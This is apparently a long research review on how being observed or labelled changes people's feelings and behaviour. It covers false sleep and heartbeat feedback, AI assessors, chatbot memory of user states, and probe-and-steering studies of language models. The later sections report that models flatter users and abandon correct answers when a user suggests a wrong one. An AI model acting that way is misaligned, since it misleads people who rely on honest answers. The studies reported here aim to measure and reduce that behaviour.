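Longer observation has not produced a clear effect either. *Does involvement in a cohort study improve health and affect health inequalities?* (Quick, Böhnke and colleagues, 2017) compared women in their second pregnancy who had already taken part in a large health study during their first with similar women who were just joining. The groups differed reliably on only one of six outcomes, with fewer of the experienced participants reporting that they drank any alcohol. If taking part had no effect, six independent tests would still produce at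 least one such result about a quarter of the time. Birth weight, the only outcome that wasn't self-reported, did not differ reliably.

### When the judge is an AI

Being watched changes people's behaviour more clearly when they want something from whoever is watching. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 people, mostly about applying for a job or a college place. Participants described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they believed an AI would assess them.

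In one of the studies, people who described themselves without being assessed averaged 5.42 on a seven-point scale of how analytically they approach tasks. People who expected a human assessor averaged 5.60, and people who expected an AI averaged 5.85. The AI group scored 0.45 standard deviations higher than the group without an assessor, and the human-assessor group scored higher by a little under half that amount. In another study, 1,789 people ranked their own attributes to win a real place in a research pool. The shift was smaller but in the same direction.

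The cause seems to be what people believe about AI. When Goergen and colleagues asked some participants to write down why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition, those participants then presented themselves as *less* analytical than people facing a human judge. If the same holds for assistants, users will hide or exaggerate their distress depending on which they think the system rewards. This is an extrapolation, since most conversations with an assistant have less at stake than a job application.

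In *When an AI Judges Your Work*, Almog, Lippman and Martin (2026) measured changes in what people produced, rather than in how they described themselves. They paid 208 online workers to write picture captions, with bonuses for the best, and truthfully told some that ChatGPT would grade them and the rest that a graduate student would. Workers with the AI grader wrote longer captions (251 characters against 229) in less time, and were nearly twice as likely to paste in text from elsewhere. Their captions were also worse than others of the same length, according to both human and AI graders. This last result is less certain because the type of grader also affected length, so adjusting for length can undo some of the benefit of randomising.

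Why people are watched can also matter. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) describes an experiment in which people played a bargaining game more fairly when they believed their choices would train an AI.

### What people tell a chatbot that others may read

No published randomized experiment seems to have tested whether telling chatbot users that the company monitors their conversations changes what they disclose. The existing evidence is less direct and mixed.

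People hold back when they can picture who will read their messages. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) describes people who share one chatbot account and can see each other's conversations. Some avoided certain topics or toned down intimate ones before they typed anything. Others polished their prompts to look competent. People were sometimes more self-conscious with close friends and siblings than with strangers who split the subscription cost with them. Tech Policy Press reports a similar finding from social media, where some participants posted less and expressed fewer emotions once they realised researchers were monitoring them.

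A company's staff or software is harder to picture than a sibling. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of American AI users said they had told a chatbot something they had kept from a friend, parent, colleague, doctor or therapist. According to PPC Land's *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026), most respondents did not know that most services train on conversations by default. DuckDuckGo markets itself on privacy, so it has an interest in alarming results. If the figures are roughly right, many people confide in chatbots without thinking anyone else is involved, so feeling watched can't change their behaviour. Warnings could change that. Google warns Gemini users not to enter anything they wouldn't want a reviewer to see, but IAPP's *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI* found no other assistant with an equally prominent warning.

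Even users who worry about privacy may forget that worry when a chatbot replies warmly. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all participants said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic. A few stuck to typing because they got carried away too easily when speaking. An assistant that softens its tone for distressed users may therefore draw out more of the information it uses to judge their distress, even from users who would be guarded with a neutral one.

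### Behaviour compared with mood

Asking people about themselves seems to have little effect on their behaviour or their mood. The average effect on health behaviour is 0.06 standard deviations, or zero if we count only the preregistered trials. Most trials of mood prompts found no reliable difference, but they were far too small to detect an effect of 0.06, which would take nearly 9,000 people in a simple two-group trial. These results therefore don't show that mood and behaviour are equally hard to change.

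The larger effects on behaviour, roughly 0.3 to 0.45, occurred in people who could see their step count or wanted an assessor's approval. They knew what was being recorded and which direction counted as better, and they could act on it. Mood is harder to change on purpose. A person who sees a low mood score can't simply decide to feel cheerful, the way they could go for a walk after seeing a low step count, but they can easily give a more cheerful answer next time.

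## What happens when people are told how they feel

When an assistant tells a user "you sound anxious", it gives her an answer she would have had to work out herself if it had asked how she felt. She may not have thought of herself as anxious until then, and she may feel or act differently once she does.

Accurate feedback makes it hard to tell whether telling people how they feel changes how they feel. If a watch shows a man that he slept badly and he is tired all day, he may be tired because of the bad night rather than the reading. Researchers therefore make up the reading, or show people real data with different labels, and randomly assign who gets which version. Other trials give people their own data to test the more practical question of whether it helps them. But the data usually comes with advice or someone to discuss it with, and either could explain any benefit.

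### One signal, two labels

Arousal makes people sweat, and sweaty skin conducts electricity better than dry skin, so a sensor can detect that someone is aroused. It can't detect whether the arousal is pleasant, because a good joke and an approaching deadline may produce the same rise. *On Being Told How We Feel* (Hollis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment that used this ambiguity to compare three ways of presenting skin-conductance data to 64 people. One described the data as showing how "alert and engaged" a person was, another as showing how "stressed", and the third gave no interpretation. People's judgments of their own emotions followed the description.

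The participants described how they had tested the system, but they deferred to it anyway. Such tests may be too easy for the system to pass, because someone who sees her "stress" rise can often find a cause in the past few minutes. If the label had been "engaged", she could have explained the same rise by her interest in the task.

Some participants overrode their own sense of how they felt because they believed the system had privileged information about their emotions. Many of the 188 people in a survey by the same researchers also expected emotion trackers to provide objective measurements. Deferring to the sensor would be sensible if it detected stress the way a thermometer detects fever, but the participants were mistaken about what it could measure.

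People seem harder to sway when they are sure of their feelings. In a small field study of smartwatch users, *The Data-Expectation Gap* (2025) found that users trusted themselves over the watch when they were certain how they felt, though a reading worse than they felt sometimes worried them. A better reading cheered some users up, but a few felt that it dismissed their bad mood.

Hollis and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that a label can change what people conclude about their emotions. It is weaker evidence that a label can change the emotions themselves, because participants may only have used a different word for the same feeling.

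### False heartbeats

EmotionCheck, a wrist device that Jean Costa and colleagues presented in 2016, vibrates to give its wearer a false signal of a slow heart rate. In an experiment with 67 people, it lowered anxiety. The obvious explanation is that people notice a slow pulse, conclude that they are calm, and become calmer.

Feedback may also change how people feel even if they conclude nothing from it. *The calming effect of a new wearable device* reports an experiment in which people prepared to give a speech while wearing a wristband that they believed was monitoring their blood pressure. In one of the two groups, the band vibrated like a slow heartbeat. That group's skin conductance rose less and its members reported less anxiety, although nobody had told them that the rhythm was their own pulse. A slow beat may be soothing in itself, as slow music can be.

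*Translation Effectiveness of Offset Heart Rate Biofeedback as a Mindless Intervention* summarises experiments with vibrations 30% slower than the wearer's heart rate. In the first, researchers told participants that the vibrations showed their real heart rate. In the follow-up, they admitted that this might not be true. Anxiety was still lower with the slow beat than with no beat, which again suggests that people don't need to be convinced that the signal is real.

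*Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* describes an experiment in which people with varying fear of heights walked towards the edge of a flat roof 20 metres up while hearing an artificial heartbeat. The speed of the heartbeat made little difference to their anxiety on its own, though a fast one should have frightened them if people read their emotions from their heartbeat. Anxiety was higher when a slow beat was loud or a fast beat was soft, which no simple theory predicts. A person's real heart rate can also move in the opposite direction to the false one. In *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, the hearts of 34 people beat slightly slower during fast feedback than during slow feedback.

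EmotionCheck is therefore better evidence that a rhythm can calm people than that telling them they are calm can do so.

### Invented sleep scores

People can't observe their own sleep, so they have little evidence to check an invented score against. Draganich and Erdal (2014), in *Placebo Sleep Affects Cognitive Functioning*, connected 50 students to a machine that recorded their brainwaves. They claimed it could measure how much of the previous night the students had spent in REM sleep, when dreams are most vivid. The students learned that people below 20% tend to do worse on tests of learning and memory, and people above 25% tend to do better. Each student then heard a randomly assigned figure of either 16.2% or 28.7%. The experimenter added that students' own impressions had little to do with actual sleep quality, to stop them from relying on those impressions.

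The students then listened to a digit every 1.6 seconds and had to add each one to the digit before it. Those told the high figure averaged 34.8 correct answers out of 50, and those told the low figure averaged 22.1. The gap was about two standard deviations, which is a very large effect for a made-up percentage. How well the students thought they had slept did not predict their scores.

The experimenter knew which figure each student had heard and might have influenced the results without meaning to. In a second experiment, with 56 students in the same two conditions, the person who gave the tests did not know. The gap fell by half, to 32.2 against 26.2. Students who had heard the high figure also produced more words beginning with a given letter, but they were not reliably better at matching symbols or remembering digits. (Draganich and Erdal had expected no effect on remembering digits,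 because lost sleep rarely impairs it.)

The second experiment also included 58 students who received no false reading. Their own sleep ratings did not reliably predict their scores, and Draganich and Erdal take this as evidence that students weren't just acting out what the researchers expected. This is not a strong test, because these students had not been told they would do badly and so had no such expectation to act out. Draganich and Erdal also compare the two main groups with published norms rather than with these students' average scores, which makes it hard to tell how much a bad reading lowered scores and how much a good one raised them.

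No other team seems to have published an attempt at direct replication. In an experiment with 16 people and rigged clocks, those who had spent five hours in bed reacted faster if they believed they had spent eight. The best later study of false feedback, *Sham sleep feedback delivered via actigraphy biases daytime symptom reports* (Gavriloff, Sheaves and colleagues, 2018), found a different pattern. Its 63 participants, all with insomnia, were given a wrist device that showed them an invented result for the night when they got up. By the evening, those shown a bad result said they were less alert and more tired than those shown a good one, but the two groups did about equally well on a test of vigilance.

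A positive number in the table means that people who got the good news did better or felt better. The first five figures are calculated from Draganich and Erdal's published averages and standard deviations.

| Experiment | Outcome | Standardised mean difference |
|---|---|---|
| Draganich and Erdal, first | Adding digits | 2.1 |
| Draganich and Erdal, second | Adding digits | 0.8 |
| Draganich and Erdal, second | Producing words | 0.6 |
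| Draganich and Erdal, second | Matching symbols | 0.4 (not significant) |
| Draganich and Erdal, second | Remembering digits | 0.2 (not significant) |
| Gavriloff and colleagues | Self-rated alertness | 0.79 |
| Gavriloff and colleagues | Self-rated sleepiness and fatigue | 0.55 |
| Gavriloff and colleagues | Vigilance test | 0.12 (not significant) |

The two studies don't directly contradict each other. The students took their tests minutes after hearing a prediction of how they would do, while the people with insomnia took theirs at the end of the day. With just over 30 people in each group, Gavriloff and colleagues could also have missed a moderate effect on vigilance. Still, there is better evidence that false feedback changes how people say they feel than that it changes what they can do. An earlier experiment also supports this. In *Misperception of Sleep can Adversely Affect Daytime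 Functioning in Insomnia*, Semler and Harvey (2005) gave 22 people with insomnia good or bad news on three mornings. They fared worse on days that began with bad news, though wrist monitors showed no difference in their sleep.

People without insomnia may be less affected by false feedback about their sleep. Robson, Ellis and Elder (2022), in *Poor false sleep feedback does not affect pre-sleep cognitive arousal*, emailed 54 people who considered themselves good sleepers a false sleep score of either 92 out of 100, with congratulations and a smiling face, or 22 out of 100, with an unhappy face. The score had no reliable effect on how much their minds raced at bedtime or on how they slept over the following week. The study measured different outcomes from the two earlier studies, so it is not a failed replication of either. Participants also received only one email, which they may have glanced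 at and forgotten. And despite rating themselves good sleepers, they averaged 9.3 on a standard questionnaire about sleep problems, on which anything above 5 usually counts as poor sleep.

### Returning people's own data

In 2014, Kramer and colleagues reported a trial of true feedback with 102 depressed patients. *Comparison of Two Ecological Momentary Intervention Modules for Treatment of Depression* (Ornée, Oldehinkel and Bastiaansen, 2021) describes its three groups. Patients in one group answered prompts about their feelings for six weeks and had weekly feedback sessions about when they had positive feelings. The second group answered the prompts without feedback, and the third only continued its usual treatment. Depressive symptoms fell in the group with feedback, and the improvement lasted. But the feelings patients reported at each prompt did not differ significantly between the groups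 during those six weeks, which is puzzling if the feedback worked by improving daily mood.

A later Dutch trial, ZELF-i, found no benefit. Bastiaansen, Ornée and colleagues (2020), in *An evaluation of the efficacy of two add-on ecological momentary intervention modules*, randomly assigned 161 outpatients starting treatment for depression to one of three groups. Two groups answered five prompts a day for 28 days and received weekly reports by email. One group's reports showed how positive feelings varied with activities, and the other's showed how negative feelings varied with events and thoughts. The control group received no prompts or reports.

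Symptom scores fell by an average of 11 points over the whole trial, from about 36 on a 30-question scale, and the three groups improved at much the same rate. The groups also did not differ reliably in social functioning or in how much control they felt they had over their lives. The trial was large enough that the researchers had calculated a 97% chance of detecting an effect as large as the initial one in Kramer's trial.

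Bastiaansen and colleagues put both trials' results on one graph to see why they differed. The patients who received feedback improved by similar amounts in both trials, but the control groups did not. In Kramer's trial, the control patients took medication without psychotherapy and barely improved. In ZELF-i, 97% of patients had psychotherapy at some point, and the control patients improved about as much as those who received feedback. The researchers suggest that this kind of feedback does some of what therapy does, so it adds little for people already in therapy. Many therapists already ask patients to record their activities and thoughts between sessions.

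That explanation is plausible, but it relies on comparing control groups from separate trials, and patients were not randomised between those trials. The sessions may also matter. Kramer's patients discussed their feedback with someone face to face every week, while those in ZELF-i did so once, at the end. Two months after the 28 days, only 57% said that they had discussed the reports with their therapist. Some of the benefit in Kramer's trial could therefore have come from another person's attention, which a chart on a phone would not provide.

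Of the patients who finished the ZELF-i programme, 86% would recommend it. In *Sleep, Health Care–Seeking Behaviors, and Perceptions*, a Canadian survey, 44% of sleep-tracker users thought that wearing a tracker had improved their sleep, and under 5% thought it had made it worse. Such approval is weak evidence that tracking helps, because patients in ZELF-i improved whether or not they received feedback.

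True feedback may help more when the reading suggests something to do. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Stabilizing Sleep Hours of Japanese Workers*, one group of workers slept longer after messages telling them they had slept less than they usually did, while another group, whose sleep was healthier to begin with, did not change. *Feasibility and Preliminary Effects of AI-Generated Personalized Sleep Feedback* reports a pilot trial in which an AI wrote high-school soccer players a message each morning, using the previous night's data. Their sleep efficiency, the share of time in bed spent asleep, improved compared with a control group's. The messages also suggested changes in behaviour, which may have helped more than the reading did, but the researchers did not measure whether the players followed the suggestions.

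### Labels that people infer

An assistant can reveal its estimate of a user's state without stating it. If the woman who quarrelled with her sister asks for help with a spreadsheet and the assistant first suggests a breathing exercise, she can guess the estimate.

In *An Audience of One* (2016), Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek showed that people who believe an advert reached them because of their own browsing treat it as a judgment about who they are. In one experiment, people who thought an advert for a refined restaurant was based on their browsing rated their own taste as more sophisticated and were more interested in the offer. In another, an advert for an environmentally friendly product made people see themselves as greener and become more willing to support an environmental charity. The advert stayed the same and only people's beliefs about its targeting varied,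 so those beliefs must have caused the effect.

People adopted the label only if it had some basis in what they had already done. This condition would protect users from absurd estimates, but not from plausible but wrong ones, such as "anxious" for someone who is angry.

People may also be more willing to believe that they have a refined palate than that they are anxious. *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy* (Grill and Andalibi, 2022) describes earlier research in which people preferred an incorrect profile when it flattered them. Some of them doubted their own view of their personality when an algorithm disagreed with it. But students asked about emotion recognition in education doubted the system instead. Whether people defer to a system seems to depend on the setting and on what they would have to accept about themselves.

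### A chatbot's "you sound anxious"

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 seems to have isolated the effect of a chatbot telling users how they feel. Several come close, but each changes something else at the same time or measures something other than mood.

In *Emotionally Aware Moderation* (2025), Su, Zierau and colleagues had 103 people take part in a simulated online discussion about abortion. Some saw an AI's reading of the emotion in their own drafts before posting, some saw a reading of other people's comments, and a control group saw neither. The readings made people more aware of their emotions and reduced hate speech, but people also expressed more anger, fear and sadness. They may just have become more willing to put these emotions into words, rather than feeling them more strongly. Each group had only 28 to 39 people, and the researchers call the effects modest.

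Experiments with chatbots have tested whole styles of conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to acknowledge and validate people's feelings and to ask open questions. Any effect on the user could come from the questions or the warmth as easily as from hearing a feeling named. *Exploring Emotion-Sensitive LLM-Based Conversational AI* (2025) found that people rated an emotionally sensitive chatbot as more capable and trustworthy than an insensitive one. That might make them readier to accept what it says about them, but the experiment didn't test this.

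Interviews show that people sometimes reject an AI's label for their feelings and sometimes come to accept it. *Speejis* (2025) describes a system that adds emotion cues to voice messages. Two participants disagreed with its readings, and the researchers played the recordings back to them. One noticed that their voice dropped at the end of sentences and could see why the system had chosen "sad", but insisted that "that is not my feeling". The other decided that the reading had been right. *Rewriting the Self* (2026) reports interviews with people whose negative thoughts an AI had rewritten more positively, in the first person. One said that it felt like the AI was "putting words in my mouth" and that the same message might be easier to accept from another person.

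Some differences between a chatbot's remark and the false readings should weaken the remark's effect. Hollis and colleagues' participants deferred to a sensor because they thought it had information they lacked. A chatbot that works from text has only what the user typed, which she can reread. She can also tell it that she is furious rather than anxious, whereas people can't reply to a sleep score. On the other hand, an assistant that listens to her voice or remembers months of conversations might also seem to have information she lacks, and it can give reasons for its reading and repeat it the next day.

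The direction of any effect is uncertain. If putting a feeling into words weakens it, accurately telling a user "you sound anxious" might calm her. But in laboratory experiments on affect labelling, people usually choose the word themselves, and they may benefit less from a word someone else chooses.

The sleep and skin-conductance experiments make it likely that such remarks sometimes change what users say about their feelings, especially when they are unsure what they feel. Whether the feelings change too is an open question, which a fairly cheap experiment could help answer. Researchers could take messages that could express either nerves or excitement and have an assistant give each user the same reply, adding "you sound anxious", "you sound excited" or neither at random. They would then ask the users how they felt and record something the users did next, such as whether they made a phone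 call they had been putting off.

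## How an assistant estimates a user's state

An assistant needs an estimate of a user's state before it can tell her that she sounds anxious or adapt its reply to her. Some products have parts built for this purpose, such as a memory of past conversations or a link to a smartwatch. Language models also infer a good deal about users from ordinary messages, whether or not anyone designed them to. Researchers can partly read these inferences from the numbers inside a model, or they can ask the model what it assumes about the user. Asking may make the model flatter the user more in its next reply.

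### What goes into an estimate

The most obvious evidence of a user's state is what the user writes. The woman who quarrelled with her sister might type "I'm furious", or her wording might show it. The model can also use earlier messages, because the software normally passes it the recent conversation along with each new message. The software may also pass along text the user never sees. *MEM-STRESS* (Shimgekar, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress-support chatbot that draws on the 12 most recent messages and a hidden note. The note contains the user's account of a recent stressful event, her ratings of her own mood and a summary of earlier conversations.

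An assistant with stored memory can keep an estimate of a user's state for months. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from the ChatGPT histories of 80 volunteers. Only 4% followed a request to remember something, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure in career decisions. The researchers found requests by searching for words like "remember" and "save", which may have missed a few, but probably too few to matter. They judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in what the user had written. This suggests that most entries were accurate when saved, but they can become outdated, since a user who was afraid of failing in March may not be afraid in June.

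Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and also found that ChatGPT had saved over 95% of entries without being asked. They report that its memory tended to turn temporary symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. If it treats moods the same way, one bad evening could become a note that the user "struggles with anxiety". In 2026, OpenAI announced a newer memory system, called "dreaming", that works in the background to build a picture of the user from many conversations. This might correct an outdated note or entrench it. Both audits examined individual saved entries, so they can't show which is more likely.

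Sensors give an assistant information that the user never typed. UbiMyTherapist, the Ottawa system that takes in heart rate and tone of voice, combines its estimate of the user's emotion with their medical history and a clinical psychology database in a profile called a "digital twin". The team plans to add live interventions triggered by the smartwatch but has not yet done so, according to the University of Ottawa's *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*. The prototype scored well for empathy and personalisation, but the study had only 24 participants, according to Popa, and a reply can seem empathetic even when it is based on a wrong estimate.

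Bodily signals are a rough guide to how someone feels. Shimgekar and colleagues note that physiological and emotional responses to stress correspond only weakly, and a racing heart may come from climbing stairs. The MEM-STRESS chatbot compares each user's smart-ring data with her own average, ignores changes under 5%, and has instructions to favor her account when it conflicts with the ring data. In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), experts who tried a similar chatbot wanted it to consider location, activity and sleep as well.

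In a four-week study with 60 adults, half used a chatbot that drew on data from a smart ring and half used one that remembered only conversations. Perceived stress fell by 14.2% in the ring group and 3.6% in the other, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the researchers did not assign people at random. The ring group also used slightly more words about their bodies (1.76% of words against 1.45%). Their chatbot brought up their physical activity in 71.8% of sessions, so it may have led them to describe stress in terms of what it measured, and those descriptions would then have fed its next estimate. But people in this group had answered a flyer offering the chance to wear a smart ring, so they may already have thought about their bodies more.

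### Estimates that nobody designed

A model can draw conclusions about a user without a memory or a sensor. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a study from the research organisation Transluce, gives the example of someone who mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar. The model gives the rate for the euro. If the person had mentioned Tokyo's Shibuya Crossing, the model would have answered as if they were in Japan. Nobody programmed the model to track nationality, but the earlier conversation affects its answer much as a nationality tracker would.

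Models' internal representations also reflect the emotional tone of a text. *TEMPER* (2026) compares how four open models represent 900 quantitative problems in their original form, in emotional language and in neutral rewordings. The emotional versions moved the representations three to four times as far from the original as the neutral ones did, and a simple formula could identify the emotional versions almost perfectly. This doesn't show that models register the writer's emotion, since people can write dramatically when calm or flatly when upset.

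### Reading a model with a linear probe

The simple formula was a *linear probe*. A language model splits a message into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each of its layers, it represents every token as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. A probe converts these numbers into a score for one property. Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, average the activations over all the tokens in a message and then calculate

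predicted score = direction vector · averaged activation + constant

The dot means to multiply each number in one list by the matching number in the other, then add up the results. Researchers find the direction vector and the constant by fitting the formula to thousands of messages whose scores they already have. They then check the formula on messages that were not used in the fitting.

Suppose a message has three tokens and the model uses only two numbers for each: (1, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 1). The average is (2, 1). If a probe for "seeks emotional support" has the direction vector (0.3, −0.1) and the constant 0.2, the predicted score is

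0.3 × 2 − 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 = 0.7

An accurate probe shows that the information is present in the activations, but the model might make no use of it. To find out, researchers can change the activations while the model is writing its reply, which is called *steering*:

new activation = old activation + strength × direction vector

A strength of −4 changes the average in the example to (0.8, 1.4) and lowers the predicted score to 0.3. If the model also writes a less comforting reply, the direction probably influences how it replies.

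Early work concentrated on demographics. *What Kind of User Are You* (Chen, 2025) describes how researchers used role-played conversations to find representations of users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, then altered them to see how the output changed. Later studies found that models need little information to form such estimates. *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that probes could predict demographics from hints such as a name. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds About Their Users… and Know It?* reports that when a different user took over mid-conversation, a small model's internal estimate of age changed within one or two turns, though the model rarely mentioned the change.

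### What the model acts on

If a model treats a man as a woman, a probe that outputs "man" is correct about the user but misses the assumption behind the model's replies. Choi and colleagues therefore looked for what they call the model's *revealed belief*, which they inferred from its answers to follow-up questions. If a user asks what to wear to a wedding and the model suggests a dress, it is treating the user as a woman. The researchers then trained a second language model, a decoder, to read the first model's activations and answer questions about the user in words.

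Choi and colleagues tested this by having two Llama models read existing real conversations between people and AI assistants. With the smaller model, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a probe trained on users' true gender did. With the larger model, the decoder was right 47% of the time, while two ways of asking the model were right 26% and 6% of the time. The researchers suggest that asking may become less reliable as models become more capable. They may be right, but the decoder's 47% is also a poor score on a question with two common answers.

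When the researchers adjusted the model's activations until the decoder's estimate of the user changed, the model's replies tended to change to match. This worked much better with a decoder connected to every layer than with one that read a single middle layer, even though the two were about equally accurate. So a decoder's accuracy doesn't guarantee that researchers have found the activations that affect the model's behaviour.

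These steering tests used gender, country, religion and occupation, which don't change during a chat. The same methods may not work as well for a passing mood. The researchers also had trouble finding questions that didn't distort the answer. When they asked the smaller Llama model to write a story about the user, the main character was almost always female, whoever the user was.

### What models assume that users want

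Cheng and colleagues studied something closer to a user's state, namely what the model assumes she is looking for. They suspected that models flatter people partly because they overestimate how often people want reassurance rather than information. ("Assumption" is their shorthand, and they don't claim that models literally hold beliefs.)

Researchers first asked models to describe the user in three possible ways, with a probability for each, and then to write a reply. One user asked whether he was wrong to ignore reserved parking signs at supermarkets. GPT-4o assigned a probability of 0.5 to his being frustrated with the signs, 0.3 to his wanting justification, and 0.2 to his rebelling against social rules.

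The researchers repeated this with 500 messages from each of several collections. In three collections about personal dilemmas and conflicts, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase and appeared in 12% to 16% of the models' descriptions. The word "validation" appeared in about 26%, compared with 2% for a collection of everyday chatbot requests. This difference doesn't show that the models were wrong, because people with personal problems probably do want more validation than people who want a short story.

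The researchers had the models score each message from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions, five of them based on psychologists' categories of social support. For comparison, three people scored 90 of the messages on the same dimensions. The table shows how well the three strongest models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama-3.3-70B, agreed with these people. The measure is AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher score to a message people rated high on a dimension than to one they rated low. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect agreement.

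| How far the user… | Expected effect on sycophancy | Agreement with people (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| seeks emotional support | more | 0.90 to 0.92 |
| seeks company | more | 0.62 to 0.74 |
| seeks to belong to a group | more | 0.71 to 0.74 |
| seeks validation | more | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| is in the right | more | 0.66 to 0.70 |
| knows more about the situation than the model | more | 0.59 to 0.71 |
| seeks information or guidance | less | 0.79 to 0.88 |
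| seeks practical help | less | 0.59 to 0.67 |
| seeks an objective view | less | 0.60 to 0.69 |

Average agreement between the models and the human scorers was about 0.72. The models were good at recognising messages that seek emotional support but only a little better than chance at recognising a wish for an objective view, which matters at least as much when someone asks whether she was unfair to her sister. The scorers were strangers guessing at what the writers wanted, so even perfect agreement would only show that models read messages the way strangers do. The newest of these models dates from 2025, so current assistants may do better.

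### Asking for the estimate can change the reply

When models had to score the user before replying, their replies were as sycophantic as usual or more so. The models had received no new information about the user, so writing down an estimate was sometimes enough to make the reply more sycophantic. This resembles measurement reactivity, in which measuring people changes them, except that here the measurement changes the assistant.

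Writing down an estimate of the user's state could affect a language model's reply because the model generates each word from everything already in the conversation, including its own words. Once it has written that the user is seeking reassurance, a reassuring reply fits the text better than a blunt one. Consistent with this, replies offered more emotional validation when the model had given the user a high score for seeking emotional support (a correlation of 0.62), and accepted the user's framing more often when it had scored the user as being in the right (0.47). But a tearful message might raise both the score and the warmth of the reply, so these correlations are weaker evidence than the comparison with ordinary replies.

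Even that comparison leaves some doubt about the cause. The researchers' questions mention validation and support, and the mention alone might push a model towards offering them. A better test would have the model answer equally long questions about something else, such as the user's writing style, before it replies.

If the finding holds up, it is a problem for an obvious tracker design, in which a model writes a note about the user's state and then replies with the note in view. The MEM-STRESS chatbot works roughly this way. Before each session, a model writes a description of the user's recent state that goes into the hidden note. A company that added such a step to make its assistant more careful could end up making it more flattering. The assistant could also become more flattering after a user asks "how do you think I'm feeling?" halfway through a conversation. Researchers can avoid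 the problem by asking the question in a copy of the conversation. Keeping old estimates in view may also affect later ones. In simulated conversations, several of the scores rose from turn to turn anyway, but they rose more steeply when the earlier scores stayed in the history.

### Steering away from flattery

Cheng and colleagues then trained 63 probes on two Llama models to predict the scores from activations. On new messages, the probes distinguished high scores from low ones with an AUC of 0.81 to 0.85 for the larger model and 0.72 to 0.81 for the smaller one. Leaving out messages with middling scores made this task easier. The probes were also trained on scores that models had stated rather than on what users wanted, so they reproduce the models' mistakes.

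Steering with these probes mostly worked as expected. Weakening the assumption that the user wanted emotional support made replies less validating and less vague. Strengthening the assumption that she wanted information also made them less validating, and slightly more likely to question how she had framed the problem. Within the range tested, this steering lowered an automated judge's overall quality scores by at most about 10%. Steering directly against sycophancy reduced it by a similar amount but cut the quality score by more than half in the worst case. Correcting the estimate of what the user wants therefore seems better than suppressing sycophancy directly.

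The direction of steering's effect on sycophancy is clearer than its size. Many of the reported correlations between steering strength and sycophancy are close to 1, but a correlation of 1 only means that sycophancy kept moving in the same direction as the steering got stronger. The change could still be small, as it was for the framing of the problem.

Contrary to what the researchers expected, strengthening the assumption that the user wanted an objective view made replies more hedged, perhaps because a model that avoids opinions also avoids saying anything definite. Factual sycophancy, where a model abandons a correct answer because the user suggests a wrong one, also increased. Otherwise, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on factual sycophancy and on replies to cancer patients whose questions contained false beliefs. Steering changes what a model assumes about the user, but the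 model still can't correct a belief it doesn't know is false.

Steering also didn't reliably change what the models said they assumed about the user. These stated assumptions moved as expected for only 17 of 27 probes on the larger model and 15 of 36 on the smaller one. What a model says it assumes seems to overlap only partly with whatever shapes its reply. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may have picked up features of language that tend to accompany an assumption, such as emotional phrasing, instead of the assumption itself.

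### What people expect from an AI

Cheng and colleagues argue that models overestimate the wish for reassurance because they learn from conversations between people, and people expect different things from a machine. The researchers had GPT-4o generate 48 pairs of questions and reviewed them by hand. In each pair, one version seeks reassurance ("Does this email sound okay? I'm worried I came off annoying") and the other asks for a critique. The researchers asked some participants what kind of support the asker was seeking, without mentioning AI. They asked others to imagine putting the question to an AI and say what kind of support they would expect.

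For the reassurance-seeking versions, 94% of answers in the first group were reassurance or comfort, compared with 58% in the AI group. For 50 Reddit posts from people asking whether they had behaved badly, the figures were 68% and 54%. The models gave both sets high scores for seeking validation, averaging above 0.72.

The gap may be partly due to the difference in wording between seeking support and expecting it, because someone might want comfort but not expect to get it from software. A second experiment avoided this problem by asking people to judge what the writer wanted from either "a message" or "a user message to an AI". They again saw more desire for information and practical help in the AI version, so the difference in expectations is probably real, though its size is uncertain. Even in the AI group, most answers to the fishing questions were reassurance or comfort, so an assistant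 that assumed everyone wanted plain information would be wrong about many of these people.

### Training on simulated users

A different approach is to train models to make better guesses, but ordinary training data rarely contains replies from someone who knew what the user was thinking. *Mind2Dialogue* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users instead. The simulator gives each user a background and a state that it updates at every turn. The state includes slow-changing parts, such as values and practical constraints, and short-lived ones, such as mood and current worries. The simulator writes the user's messages from this state, and an assistant called the Oracle, which also has access to the state, writes the replies. The researchers then train another model to produce the Oracle's replies from the conversation alone.

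After training on 8,244 examples, three open models followed users' preferences more often, with gains of 26.6 to 40.9 percentage points. One of them, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 23.4% to 56.8%, still far below GPT-5-mini's 90.8%. Two of the models also improved on tests of whether a model can work out what a character in a story believes or will do. The third, OLMo-3-7B, followed preferences more often but got worse at two of these tasks, losing 8.2 points on one and 7.0 on the other, and improved slightly on a third.

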